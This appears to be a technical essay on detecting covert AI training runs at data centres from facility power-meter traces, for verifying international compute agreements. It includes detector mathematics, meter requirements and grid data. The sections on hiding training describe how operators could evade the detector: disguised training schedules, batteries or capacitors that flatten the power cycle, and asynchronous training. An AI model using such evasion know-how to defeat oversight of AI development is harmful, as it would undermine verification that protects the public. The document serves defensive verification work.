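### Adding up ten thousand chips

A facility meter shows synchronised swings at full size, while independent ones largely cancel. A drop of 30% from 850 watts is 255 watts. If 10,000 chips drop together, the site's load falls by

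10,000 × 255 W = 2.55 MW.

If the chips vary independently, the total swing grows only with the square root of their number, because their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. It is then on the order of

√10,000 × 255 W = 25.5 kW.

Compared with a peak load of 8.5 megawatts, the synchronised swing is 30% and the independent one only 0.3%.

Real chips can also lie between these two extremes. For N chips with a standard deviation σ and the same correlation r between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

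σ√[N + N(N − 1)r].

With r = 1 this gives the synchronised result, and with r = 0 the independent one. Among 10,000 chips, a correlation of 0.01 raises the fluctuation from 25.5 kilowatts to about 256 kilowatts. So a weak common influence, such as software that sends out requests in waves, could make an inference site's power draw fluctuate far more than the square-root rule suggests. Building a baseline therefore requires measuring this correlation across multiple servers, because tests on a single server cannot reveal it.

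The rule also shows how conservative the inference model is. The model applies 40% noise to the whole site, as if it were a single server. If 1,250 independent eight-chip servers shared the work, the same noise in each would average out to about 1% of the site's peak.

Measurements support the distinction between synchronised and independent loads, though on a much smaller scale. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran jobs on up to 16 servers and found that the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, both for fine-tuning a language model and for training an image generator. From 2 to 16 servers, it therefore grew by a factor of eight, whereas with independent servers it would have grown by a factor of about 2.8.

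They also cite an earlier study by Patel and colleagues of how much of their available power cloud data centres leave unused at their busiest. Training left only about 3% unused, because its servers peak at the same time. Inference left about 21%, even though individual inference servers also had high peaks.

For the same reason, a single chip is a poor model of a data centre. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, it drew about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts over the cycle. A single chip doesn't have to wait for others, so the deep low-power phase never occurs.

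### Recorded power profiles

Vercellino and colleagues built their baseline from power recordings made at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, on servers with four H100 chips each. They read the processors' power ten times a second, which is fast enough to follow a cycle of about one second. The readings came from the processors' own sensors. Nvidia puts the error of the sensors on its chips at about 5%.

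Training and fine-tuning showed features that the Ko and Zhu equations leave out. Fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model, began with about three minutes of rising power while the servers loaded the model and data. Training of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 paused regularly to produce test images. Total power during this training, on 16 servers, ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, a far larger swing than the 30% dip in the equations. If a baseline contains only the steady cycle, such start-ups and tests would appear as departures from normal load.

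For inference, they served Llama 3 70B on one server and varied the number of requests. Power rose with the request rate but soon levelled off, reaching about 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second, or 80% of the processors' rated 3.5 kilowatts. A busy server would therefore draw well above the 50% average in the inference model, although quiet periods would lower a site's average. Sudden drops in power also interrupted the steady load.

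Coding questions and ordinary conversation produced similar power profiles at the same request rate. This supports Scher and Thiergart's expectation that inspectors could record a baseline on harmless requests, at least for one model on one server. The request rate affected the power profile more than the subject did, so the recordings would need to cover both quiet and busy hours.

The two phases of inference also appear on other chips. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a smaller Llama model running on an AMD MI300X. Prefill took up the first second of each 3.2-second round and behaved very differently from the decode that followed. Short spikes exceeded the chip's rated power throughout. Prefill length depends on the prompts, but one second is ten times the pulse length in the inference model.

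The best view of a full-size training run comes from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It shows about 200 seconds of power readings from a large production job on H100 chips, scaled to a maximum of 1 rather than given in watts. Most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a wider range than Ko and Zhu chose for the cadence.

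The dips can also be much deeper. According to Choukse and colleagues, a chip can draw close to its rated power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. The H100s in the government laboratory were rated at 700 watts and idled at 72.5, so a drop to idle would be about 90%. The swing of a whole server is smaller because its other parts keep drawing power. Deeper dips would make training easier to detect than the simulations suggest. But the engineers report intervals between dips from less than a second to tens of seconds, and a run with one dip every ten seconds would fall well outside the simulated range of cadences.

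### From single jobs to whole sites

Vercellino and colleagues used their recordings to simulate two sites, one with 10 megawatts of computing for training and fine-tuning and the other with 1 megawatt for inference. Their method resembles Sandia's simulation of a plant. For the training site, a program uses logs from the Shanghai AI Laboratory to generate a list of jobs with start times and sizes. It assigns the jobs to free servers in order of arrival, plays back the power recorded for each type of job, and adds up the power of all the servers. For the inference site, the program takes the pattern of requests from Microsoft's cloud logs and starts enough copies of the model to answer within ten seconds.

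They simulated a full year in one-minute steps. The table gives the average power and, in brackets, its standard deviation over the year.

| Average share of servers in use | Training site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW (0.85) | 0.26 MW (0.06) |
| 40% | 3.56 MW (1.59) | 0.39 MW (0.11) |
| 60% | 4.74 MW (1.91) | 0.53 MW (0.15) |
| 80% | 5.91 MW (1.78) | 0.66 MW (0.13) |

Even with every server busy, the training site peaked at about 73% of its rated power and the inference site at 80%. A verifier who calculated the expected load from the equipment's ratings would overestimate it considerably.

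The training site's power draw also varies widely. With 60% of the servers in use on average, its standard deviation is 40% of its mean, so a baseline for total power alone would have to treat changes of a couple of megawatts as normal. The operator's job list could narrow that range, since much of the variation comes from jobs starting and stopping. The simulation's one-minute steps are too coarse to show the training cycle, so it complements the equations of Kimpson and colleagues but cannot replace them.

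Over longer periods, training and inference almost reverse their short-term load patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, describes large training runs as a nearly constant load from hour to hour, while inference load rises and falls with user activity. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) puts average power at 98.7% of peak power for a typical training site and 92.3% for an inference site. These figures come from an artificial load generator, which the study used because measured traces were unavailable.

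The contrast holds only when one long run fills the site. Vercellino and colleagues' training site handled thousands of shorter jobs a day, and its load also had a daily rhythm because job submissions rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. An hourly baseline can help check what kind of business a site does, but a daily rhythm does not prove that the site runs only inference.

### How far anyone has checked the models

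Large cloud companies treat the power use of their sites as a business secret, so none of these simulations has been fully validated against the type of site it represents. Ko and Zhu compared the shape of their simulated traces with public examples from Google and with measurements on chips and racks. The shapes matched well, although the dominant frequencies differed. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta also told them that the simulated behaviour agreed with their experience. These comparisons support the two-phase cycle, but they provide little evidence on whether the ranges in the table are right or how often each value occurs.

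The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues have not compared it with any measured trace. They plan to record multi-chip training with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware. The recordings that Vercellino and colleagues published would allow a first check of the inference model for a single server. Vercellino and colleagues also base their whole-site results on real recordings of jobs, but they leave out cooling and take the timing of jobs and requests from other operators. They caution that this timing may not be typical of commercial sites.

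UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and south-east England, publishes half-hourly whole-site load figures for 96 data centres. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used them to trace the arrival of new AI chips between 2023 and 2026. The figures can test a simulated daily pattern but not individual training cycles, because each reading averages over about 1,800 cycles at 1 Hz. They are also percentages of the capacity each customer has booked, so they fall when a customer books more capacity, even if the load stays the same.

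### Innocent changes in the load

Even an accurate baseline goes out of date. A new model can change how often and how far the load dips, and new chips can change the scale of the load. One rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. Maintenance takes servers out of use for hours or days. A verifier can plan for these changes if the operator announces them, and can make new recordings where necessary.

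Failures happen without warning. When a chip fails during a large run, the other chips may have to stop until the software restores a saved copy of the model. Faults outside the building can have larger effects. Vercellino and colleagues describe a 2024 incident in Virginia in which 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load left the grid within 82 seconds of a fault on a power line. Automatic switches can disconnect data centres to protect their equipment.

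The power used for cooling changes with the weather. During the British heatwaves of summer 2025, Computer Weekly found a marked rise in power use at small data centres. It attributed the rise to their older air-conditioning units, which draw two or three times their normal power above 30°C, even when the computing load stays the same. Large sites with liquid cooling are less sensitive to heat. Ko and Zhu treat cooling as constant, which is reasonable over a few minutes but not over a summer. Metering the supply to the racks would avoid much of the problem, because it leaves out the central cooling plant.

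Operators also have good reasons to smooth out the power swings of the training cycle. Swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and disturb the grid, and utilities may limit how fast or how far a site's load can change. Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies: extra calculations that fill the dips, a setting that keeps each chip above a minimum power, and batteries or similar storage in the racks. In a simulation on their production trace, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even then, a chip's power can vary by at least 20% of its rating, because brief peaks may exceed the rating by 10%.

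Smoothing weakens the signal a verifier would look for, whether or not the operator has anything to hide, so the baseline should include it as part of the normal load. Where a site uses storage, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the cycle is still visible.

### Load shifted at the grid's request

Some data centres have begun to change their power use on demand, and a British trial in December 2025 shows how quickly they can do it. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes the trial, which used 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in a London data centre. The chips drew about 130 kilowatts in total. For five days, a scheduler started training jobs at random to imitate a busy commercial site, while the grid company National Grid and EPRI, an electricity research institute, sent 22 requests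 to change the load, some without warning.

Emerald AI's control software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and limited the power of individual chips. After one surprise request, the cluster cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds, and after another it cut 40% in about a minute. It also held reductions of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. The 22 requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the partners report that the cluster met every one. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts these targets as "grid events", which makes the trial sound larger. The partners have a commercial interest in the result, and the cluster was tiny compared with a large training site.

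A 30% fall in load in 40 seconds would look like a major change of work to a verifier who didn't know the cause. A power limit also slows the chip down, so any training on it should have longer cycles and shallower swings. If an operator responds by sending inference requests to another region, the load there rises at the same time, and the baselines of both sites are wrong for a few hours.

The trial also produced something close to a working baseline. Emerald AI took power readings from the chips every few seconds and built a model that estimated the consumption of the whole rack, including its processors, network and storage. It checked the estimates against rack meters that reported every 20 seconds or every minute. As the trial went on, the software learned how different types of job responded to power limits and pauses. An operator that needs such a model to meet grid requirements could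 also use it to explain its load to a verifier, although the verifier would have to test the model independently.

Flexible operation is likely to become more common. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announced a coalition in September to promote it, and the partners in the London trial plan to use the method at a Virginia site of nearly 100 megawatts. Grid companies record the reductions they request, so a verifier could check these records against the meter readings without relying on the operator. The records would explain the fall in total power, but would not show which jobs kept running while power was low.

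## Finding a training run at the facility meter

A verifier who has simulated normal load still needs a way to score a real meter trace against it. Kimpson and colleagues base their score on the cadence of training iterations. Their detector, which they call a Viterbi tracker after its search algorithm, looks for a narrow peak in the power spectrum that lasts for minutes. It lets the peak drift because the cadence of a real run drifts. The tracker needs no examples of hidden training and assumes only that training has a cadence that changes slowly.

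### From meter readings to a map of frequencies

A five-minute trace at 20 readings a second contains 6,000 readings. The tracker subtracts the average from each reading and cuts the trace into frames of 16 seconds, or 320 readings. Each frame starts 8 seconds after the previous one, which gives 36 overlapping frames.

For each frame, the tracker then calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency:

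S(k, j) = |Σₘ w(m) · x(160j + m) · e^(−2πikm/320)|².

Here x is the trace, j is the frame number, m indexes the readings within the frame, and w tapers the readings toward both ends of the frame. The sum is large when the readings rise and fall in step with a wave of k/16 cycles per second.

A 16-second frame divides the spectrum into bins 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) wide. The tracker searches the 23 bins from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, a band slightly wider than the simulated range of training cadences. This bin width suits the signal because random jitter of 10% in the length of each cycle spreads a 1 Hz peak over about 2π × 0.1² × 1 Hz, or 0.063 Hz, which is almost exactly one bin.

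The next step compares each bin with the others in its frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln (median of S over the 23 bins of frame j).

A bin at the median has a contrast L of 0, and a bin with 20 times the median power has an L of ln 20, or about 3.0. If the whole site's fluctuations double, every S in the frame grows by the same factor and L stays the same. A steady calibration error cancels in the same way, so the constant 1% bias that limits material accounting at a plutonium plant does not affect L.

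The five-minute trace is now a map of 36 columns and 23 rows. A training run with a steady cadence appears on it as a bright horizontal stripe, one with a drifting cadence appears as a stripe that bends, and inference appears only as speckle.

### The best path through the map

The tracker looks for the path from the first frame to the last that collects the most contrast. The path occupies one bin per frame, and every jump costs it points. With kⱼ for the bin it occupies in frame j, the score is

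V = (1/36) · max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where the maximum runs over all possible paths. Kimpson and colleagues set the penalty λ to 1, so a move to the neighbouring bin costs one point and a move of three bins costs three.

Without the penalty, the path could jump to the brightest bin in every frame, so pure noise would score highly. If the penalty were very large, the path could not move at all, and the tracker would lose a drifting run. At λ = 1, moving one bin away for a single frame and then back subtracts two points, so it raises the score only if that bin has more than e², or about 7.4, times the power of the bin the path left. A lasting change of cadence incurs the penalty for the move only once. Suppose the cadence always has 20 times the median power and moves by one bin every three frames. The path then gains 3.0 points per frame and loses one point for each of about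 12 moves, so it scores 3.0 − 12/36, or about 2.7.

The penalty corresponds to assuming that the probability of a jump shrinks by a factor of e for every bin of distance. Away from the edges of the band, the cadence then has a 46% chance of staying in its bin from one frame to the next and a 17% chance of moving to each neighbouring bin.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths (roughly 10⁴⁹), far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one with about 19,000 comparisons. If the best path passes through a certain bin, its first part must be the best path to that bin, so the algorithm can move through the frames in order and keep only the best path to each bin. Here is an invented example with three bins and three frames. Each cell gives the contrast and, in brackets, the best total of any path to that cell.

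| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.3 (2.3) | 0.2 (2.5) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.2 (3.2) | 0.6 (3.8) |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.5) | 2.5 (4.7) |

The 3.2 in the middle is the 2.0 points at 0.8750 Hz, minus 1 for moving up a bin, plus 2.2 for the bin it reaches. The highest total in the last frame is 4.7. Tracing the choices back from there gives a path that climbs one bin per frame and scores 4.7/3, or about 1.6. The best path at a fixed frequency totals 3.3 and scores 1.1.

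The method comes from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Suvorova, Sun and colleagues (2016) used it in *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star* to look for the faint, continuous signal that a spinning neutron star should emit. The signal's frequency wanders because the star's spin does. They divided about a year of data into ten-day blocks and assumed that, from one block to the next, the frequency was equally likely to stay in its bin, rise by one bin or fall by one bin. According to Suvorova and colleagues, such trackers perform about equally well whatever the exact jump probabilities, as long as these roughly match the real wandering, so the choice of λ = 1 is probably not critical.

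### Setting the threshold from normal load

The tracker finds a best path through any map, even one of pure noise. In one trace from Kimpson and colleagues, a simulated site runs only inference and its usual small background jobs. The best path links chance fluctuations and scores 0.73, meaning its bins averaged about twice the median power (e^0.73 ≈ 2.1) after jump penalties. A path that stayed in one bin of random noise would average slightly below zero, so the 0.73 comes entirely from the tracker's ability to choose among bins.

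Deciding whether 0.73 is suspicious requires the simulated baseline. No formula gives the distribution of V for a site without the large training run, so Kimpson and colleagues generate many such traces, score them all, and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold is about 0.91, so the tracker correctly does not flag the inference trace. Two traces with large training runs appear beside it. In one, the cadence stays at 0.9 Hz and the path follows it throughout. In the other, the cadence wanders across most of the band, and the path follows it closely except for one brief excursion, where the penalty for the extra jumps would have outweighed the gain in contrast.

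The simulated normal load includes eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the threshold already allows for some permitted training. Removing these jobs changed the detection rates by at most two percentage points.

The main results rest on 200 traces without the large run and 200 with it. If a threshold wrongly flags two of the 200 traces without the run, the estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.6%. More simulation would narrow that range but cannot show whether a real site behaves like the simulated one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore advise a verifier to set the threshold from recordings made at the site when it is known to be free of training, or from artificial traces derived from each measured trace.

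### Detection when the cadence drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker at six levels of drift. It detected all 200 training traces when the cadence typically strayed by up to 0.4 Hz from its starting value, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The two largest drifts are stress tests, since real slowdowns of tens of per cent would move a 1 Hz cadence by only a few tenths of a hertz.

Two standard tests for a fixed frequency were run on the same traces. The spectral matched filter finds the highest peak in a spectrum averaged over the whole five minutes. It detected 98% of the runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. Its frequency bins are only about 0.02 Hz wide, which makes it very sensitive to a stationary peak, but a drift of 0.1 Hz in either direction spreads the peak over ten bins. The multitaper F-test checks for a wave with a consistent phase throughout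 the trace. It never detected more than 3% of the runs, because the ordinary jitter between cycles is enough to disrupt the phase.

A comparison with the best possible test shows how much room the tracker leaves for improvement. Kimpson and colleagues approximated the likelihood ratio of the Neyman–Pearson lemma by asking which average spectrum explains a trace better, that of training or that of normal load. For a measured spectrum I(f) and an average spectrum S(f), the fit is

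ℓ(S) = −Σ [ln S(f) + I(f)/S(f)],

summed over the frequencies in the band. They calculated it for 61 possible cadences, each with an average spectrum from 2,000 simulated traces. This test detected every run at every level of drift. It isn't a practical detector, because it knows the exact spectra of both kinds of load. But it does show that five minutes of simulated data contain enough information, and that the tracker misses at most 4% of what is there.

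These rates apply to an operator who trains without trying to hide it, at a site without other machinery that has a similar rhythm.

### The slowest meter that works

The verifier chooses the meter, and a faster one costs more and produces more data. Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for the slowest meter that would still detect at least about 90% of runs. They found that it must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second.

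Sampling theory sets the minimum reading rate. A meter that takes fₛ readings a second can represent only cycles slower than fₛ/2. Faster ones appear at a false frequency, |f − n·fₛ|, where n is the whole number that brings the result below fₛ/2. With one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz, which is outside the search band. The tracker detected nearly all runs at 20, 10, 5 and 2 readings a second, but only 33% at one reading a second. At one reading every two seconds, it did no better than chance.

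Two readings a second may be too few in practice. At that rate, cadences between 1 and 1.5 Hz are too fast for the meter, and the tracker finds them only because they reappear at a false frequency inside the band, as when a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up at 0.7 Hz. Many meters filter out such false frequencies before sampling. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the top of the search band. A verifier ordering equipment should use the higher figure.

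Averaging causes a different loss. A meter that averages over τ seconds multiplies the height of a wave of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

If τ is exactly one cycle, the high and low halves cancel and the swing disappears. The table gives the share of the swing that remains.

| Averaging time | Cadence 0.5 Hz | Cadence 1 Hz | Cadence 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 s | 97% | 90% | 78% |
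| 0.5 s | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 s | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 2 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With half-second averaging, the tracker still detected 94% of runs, even though the averaging removes more than two-thirds of the swing at a fast cadence. The comparison with the median helps because the averaging also weakens noise at nearby frequencies. One-second averaging eliminates the swing in the middle of the band but barely reduces slower fluctuations, and detection fell to 32% even at 20 readings a second.

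The power supplies and wiring between the chips and the meter must also let the cadence through. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated wiring that removed half of the swing around one frequency, detection hardly changed. Removing 90 to 100% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

High precision matters much less. The simulated meter has a random error of about 0.5% of its average reading. Within the search band, even away from the peak, the background noise of a training trace has about a thousand times as much power as this error.

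### What ordinary grid data would miss

Most utilities record electricity use too infrequently to show the power swings of a training run. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If a run's power swings once per second, a five-minute average covers 300 cycles, and by the formula above it preserves no more than about 0.1% of the swing. Readings five minutes apart also cannot show a one-second rhythm, so what remains of the swing is useless for detection.

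Grid companies also have faster instruments. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) compared them for the US Department of Energy in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. SCADA, the system that control rooms use to follow the grid, typically updates every 1 to 5 seconds. Phasor measurement units, which track the voltage and current at a substation, report 30 to 120 times a second. The relevant standard requires the common types of these units to be accurate for oscillations from 0.1 to at least 2 Hz, which covers the tracker's whole search band.

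| Source of data | Usual rate | 1 Hz cadence | 0.2 Hz cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling data | one value per 5 to 15 minutes | lost | lost |
| SCADA | one value per 1 to 5 seconds | lost or at a false frequency | visible if updates come at least every 2 seconds |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 to 120 values a second | visible | visible |

False frequencies have already misled engineers. In October 2024, a phasor unit in Texas that reported 30 times a second showed the load of a large cryptocurrency mine swinging by 25 megawatts about 7.5 times a second. A faster recorder at the same place showed that the load was actually swinging by 50 megawatts about 23 times a second. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the false frequency to the unit's reporting rate (30 − 23 = 7) and the smaller swing to its internal filters.

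SCADA data may still be of some use when one run spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for substations whose loads move together from one second to the next. Their index is the share of all fluctuation that one common pattern can explain. For N substations with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it equals

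[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

With three substations, the index is 0.33 when the loads are independent, 0.67 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The method raises an alarm using a running score of the same form as Page's test. On a simulated grid with three data centres, it distinguished synchronised periods from normal ones well. But Chaudhary and colleagues assume that each synchronised period lasts 10 to 30 seconds, which makes it slower and more conspicuous than the one-second cycle.

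### Cadences at real sites

Everything the tracker has detected so far was simulated, which Kimpson and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Other data-centre load models are also based on little measurement. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) graded the evidence in 160 documents and found no model of a specific data centre that had been fixed in advance and then validated against a separate measured disturbance. That review mostly covers how sites react to grid faults.

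In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy in Virginia noticed power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line just after another line had failed, and at first suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. In the utility's published analysis, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data centre whose load was cycling at 0.4 Hz. The load had been cycling before the failure, which only shifted more of the swing onto one line.

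This is encouraging for the tracker, because it shows that such a cycle can pass through a real site's power equipment and remain visible at a substation. The same data also expose a weakness in the search band, since the most common rate was 0.2 Hz, below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Mishra and colleagues examined about a year of recordings, going back to the day the load was connected. The cycle ran at 0.7 Hz in the first summer, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared only after almost a year. The 0.2 Hz rate drifted continuously in December 2024 but held steady in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days before another replaced it. The engineers, who could not see what work produced the cycle, concluded that such changes make it hard to define normal behaviour for a baseline.

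Other sources also put many cadences below the band. Chatterjee and colleagues give 0.1 to 1 Hz as the typical range, and so does *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), which assumes iterations of one to ten seconds. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) found that the deepest dips in the large production trace published by Choukse and colleagues came about 22 seconds apart, or at 0.045 Hz.

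Slow runs may still leave a trace inside the band, because a cycle with abrupt changes also produces overtones at multiples of its own frequency. Mishra and colleagues found overtones of the 0.4 Hz cycle at 0.8 and 1.2 Hz. Similarly, a run at 0.2 Hz might show up at 0.4 or 0.6 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, because they studied only cadences within the band.

A verifier could also extend the search to lower frequencies, but this would require longer frames. A 16-second frame holds about five cycles at 0.3 Hz, while five cycles at 0.1 Hz take 50 seconds. A five-minute trace would then yield 11 frames instead of 36, and the cadence would have more time to drift within each one. Longer traces would partly make up for this. The meter could also be slower, since one reading a second is enough for any cycle below 0.5 Hz. I expect a working system would run two or three trackers side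 by side, each with frames suited to its own range of cadences.

This approach still cannot detect asynchronous training, in which groups of chips do not wait for one another. Their dips would not coincide, so the meter would show no peak. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods sacrifice some accuracy or learn less reliably, which is one reason large runs have stayed synchronous.

### What hiding costs the operator

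Kimpson and colleagues also tested the tracker against operators who know exactly how it works and change their training to evade it. They tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings, with 200 traces for each. The tracker detected at least 95% of the traces at 43 of the 46 settings. But seven of the eight strategies hid a large share of runs from the fixed-frequency tests, and one of these hid 88% without slowing the training.

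Only one strategy seriously weakened the tracker. Against its most effective form, the tracker detected only 27% of five-minute windows at a false-alarm rate of 1%, although a full day of observation still exposed 87% of such runs. The chips stayed busy throughout, but the model learned less, which measurements of chip speed alone would not show.

To measure how much extra computing the disguise requires, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of text, three times normally and three times with the disguise. The disguised runs needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, give or take 6 percentage points. Tuning the settings separately for each kind of run reduced the extra computing only slightly, to 81%. Another form of the strategy hid fewer windows (55%) and needed 267% more computing.

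At 93%, a run that would normally take 30 days on a given set of chips would take 58. This is much more than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart guessed might defeat simple measures of chip activity. The slowdown would matter even to a state, because the extra weeks also give the verifier more chances to detect the run. But the model was thousands of times smaller than those an agreement would cover, and nobody knows whether the percentage holds at that scale. Kimpson and colleagues also tested the strategies only one at a time and measured the slowdown for only four of the eight.

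A better detector might recover part of what the strategy hides. The tracker scores only the single best path, but adding up the evidence from all paths should in theory work better. Kimpson and colleagues tried this with a related method, the forward algorithm. On fresh traces, detection of the two forms rose from 28% to 36% and from 45% to 61%. The forward algorithm still missed most of the windows that the tracker had missed, so the problem is largely the weak signal.

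### Storage between the chips and the meter

Energy storage could hide a training run from the facility meter without slowing the training or making it less efficient. A battery or capacitor that charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute can keep the metered power nearly constant. Kimpson and colleagues accept that a large enough store would erase the signature at the meter, but they did not simulate one. The operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would lose some energy in every charging cycle.

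Honest operators may need such equipment to meet grid rules. Southern Company, a US utility, now limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts in any narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. For a regular cycle in which power drops by D and stays high for a share d of the time, the main wave in the spectrum has a height of

(2D/π) · sin(πd).

A 100-megawatt run whose power drops by 30%, with the high phase lasting 70% of each cycle, therefore produces a wave of about 15 megawatts, well over the limit. An operator would have to smooth the wave to connect such a run.

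Chip makers have begun to build energy storage into their racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks whose power supplies contain capacitors that store 65 joules per chip. In a test that involved training a language model, the company found that the capacitors largely removed the rapid power swings at the rack's input. Jensen and colleagues rate the same capacitors as useful only for swings of up to about 60 milliseconds.

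The two assessments are compatible, because the storage a chip needs depends on how deep and how long its dips are. Flattening a regular cycle takes D · d · (1 − d) · T joules, where D is now the drop in watts and T the length of the cycle in seconds. A chip that falls from 850 to 595 watts for 0.3 seconds of every second needs about 54 joules, which the capacitors can store. A drop of 1,080 watts would use up 65 joules in 60 milliseconds. The capacitors could therefore hide a shallow one-second cycle from a facility meter, but not a deep one or one that lasts ten seconds.

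Batteries can cover the longer cycles. *EasyRider* is a Stanford design that places a battery and filter between each rack and the rest of the building and spreads a sudden drop over 30 seconds or more. Its control rule passes on only a fraction

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

of a swing at frequency f, where β sets how fast the power may change. With an assumed β of 0.1 per second, about 1.6% of a 1 Hz swing would reach the meter. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* already regards rack-level storage as technically mature.

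The verifier can respond by metering between the store and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the store itself would also work, because a store that cancels the training cycle has to charge and discharge at the same frequency. The more the store flattens the load on the grid, the more clearly the cycle shows in the power flowing in and out of the store.

This is simple if one large battery serves the whole site or a row of racks. If every rack has its own storage, the verifier has to put meters inside the racks, much closer to the chips and to equipment the operator would prefer to keep private. A 100-megawatt site with 200-kilowatt racks has about 500 of them. Metering a random sample might be enough, since a large synchronous run occupies many racks at once. If a run used half of the racks and the operator could not predict which ones the verifier would meter, the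 chance that ten meters would all miss it is about one in a thousand.

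## Classifiers that learn what training looks like

The tracker at the facility meter looks for one feature of training that its designers knew in advance. A classifier, the default design in Scher and Thiergart's scheme, instead learns from labelled examples which patterns distinguish training from other workloads. Two studies from 2026 tested classifiers close to the hardware, one using chips' own telemetry and the other using a probe on a chip's power cable.

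### Earlier detectors for mining and supercomputer jobs

Security researchers used such classifiers before anyone proposed them for AI agreements. Criminals sometimes secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and because mining repeats one calculation, it produces a characteristic pattern of processor activity. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) read 28 event counters ten times a second while laptops either mined one of 11 currencies or did other demanding work, such as encoding video or running a game. Five seconds of readings were enough for almost perfect classification. They argued that a miner could disguise the pattern only by mining more slowly, which would cut the profit, but a government that wants a prohibited AI model might accept slower computing.

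Other researchers tried to recognise jobs on supercomputers. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used power draw. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used seven readings from each chip, including its power, temperature and memory use, to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each of 3,430 labelled jobs was training. One method was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job but only 82% on the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data and look alike while doing so.

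The people running these jobs had no reason to hide them. Ansari therefore rated such classifiers in April 2026 as ready for cooperative data centres, but found no systematic tests of them against deliberate evasion.

### From readings to a decision

Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). They used nine on-chip counters that Nvidia's standard software can read on any recent Nvidia chip. The counters cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second adds almost no overhead, whereas detailed profiling can make the same work take 13 to 54 times as long.

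The study covers 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. They count 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdown by category adds up to 149. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

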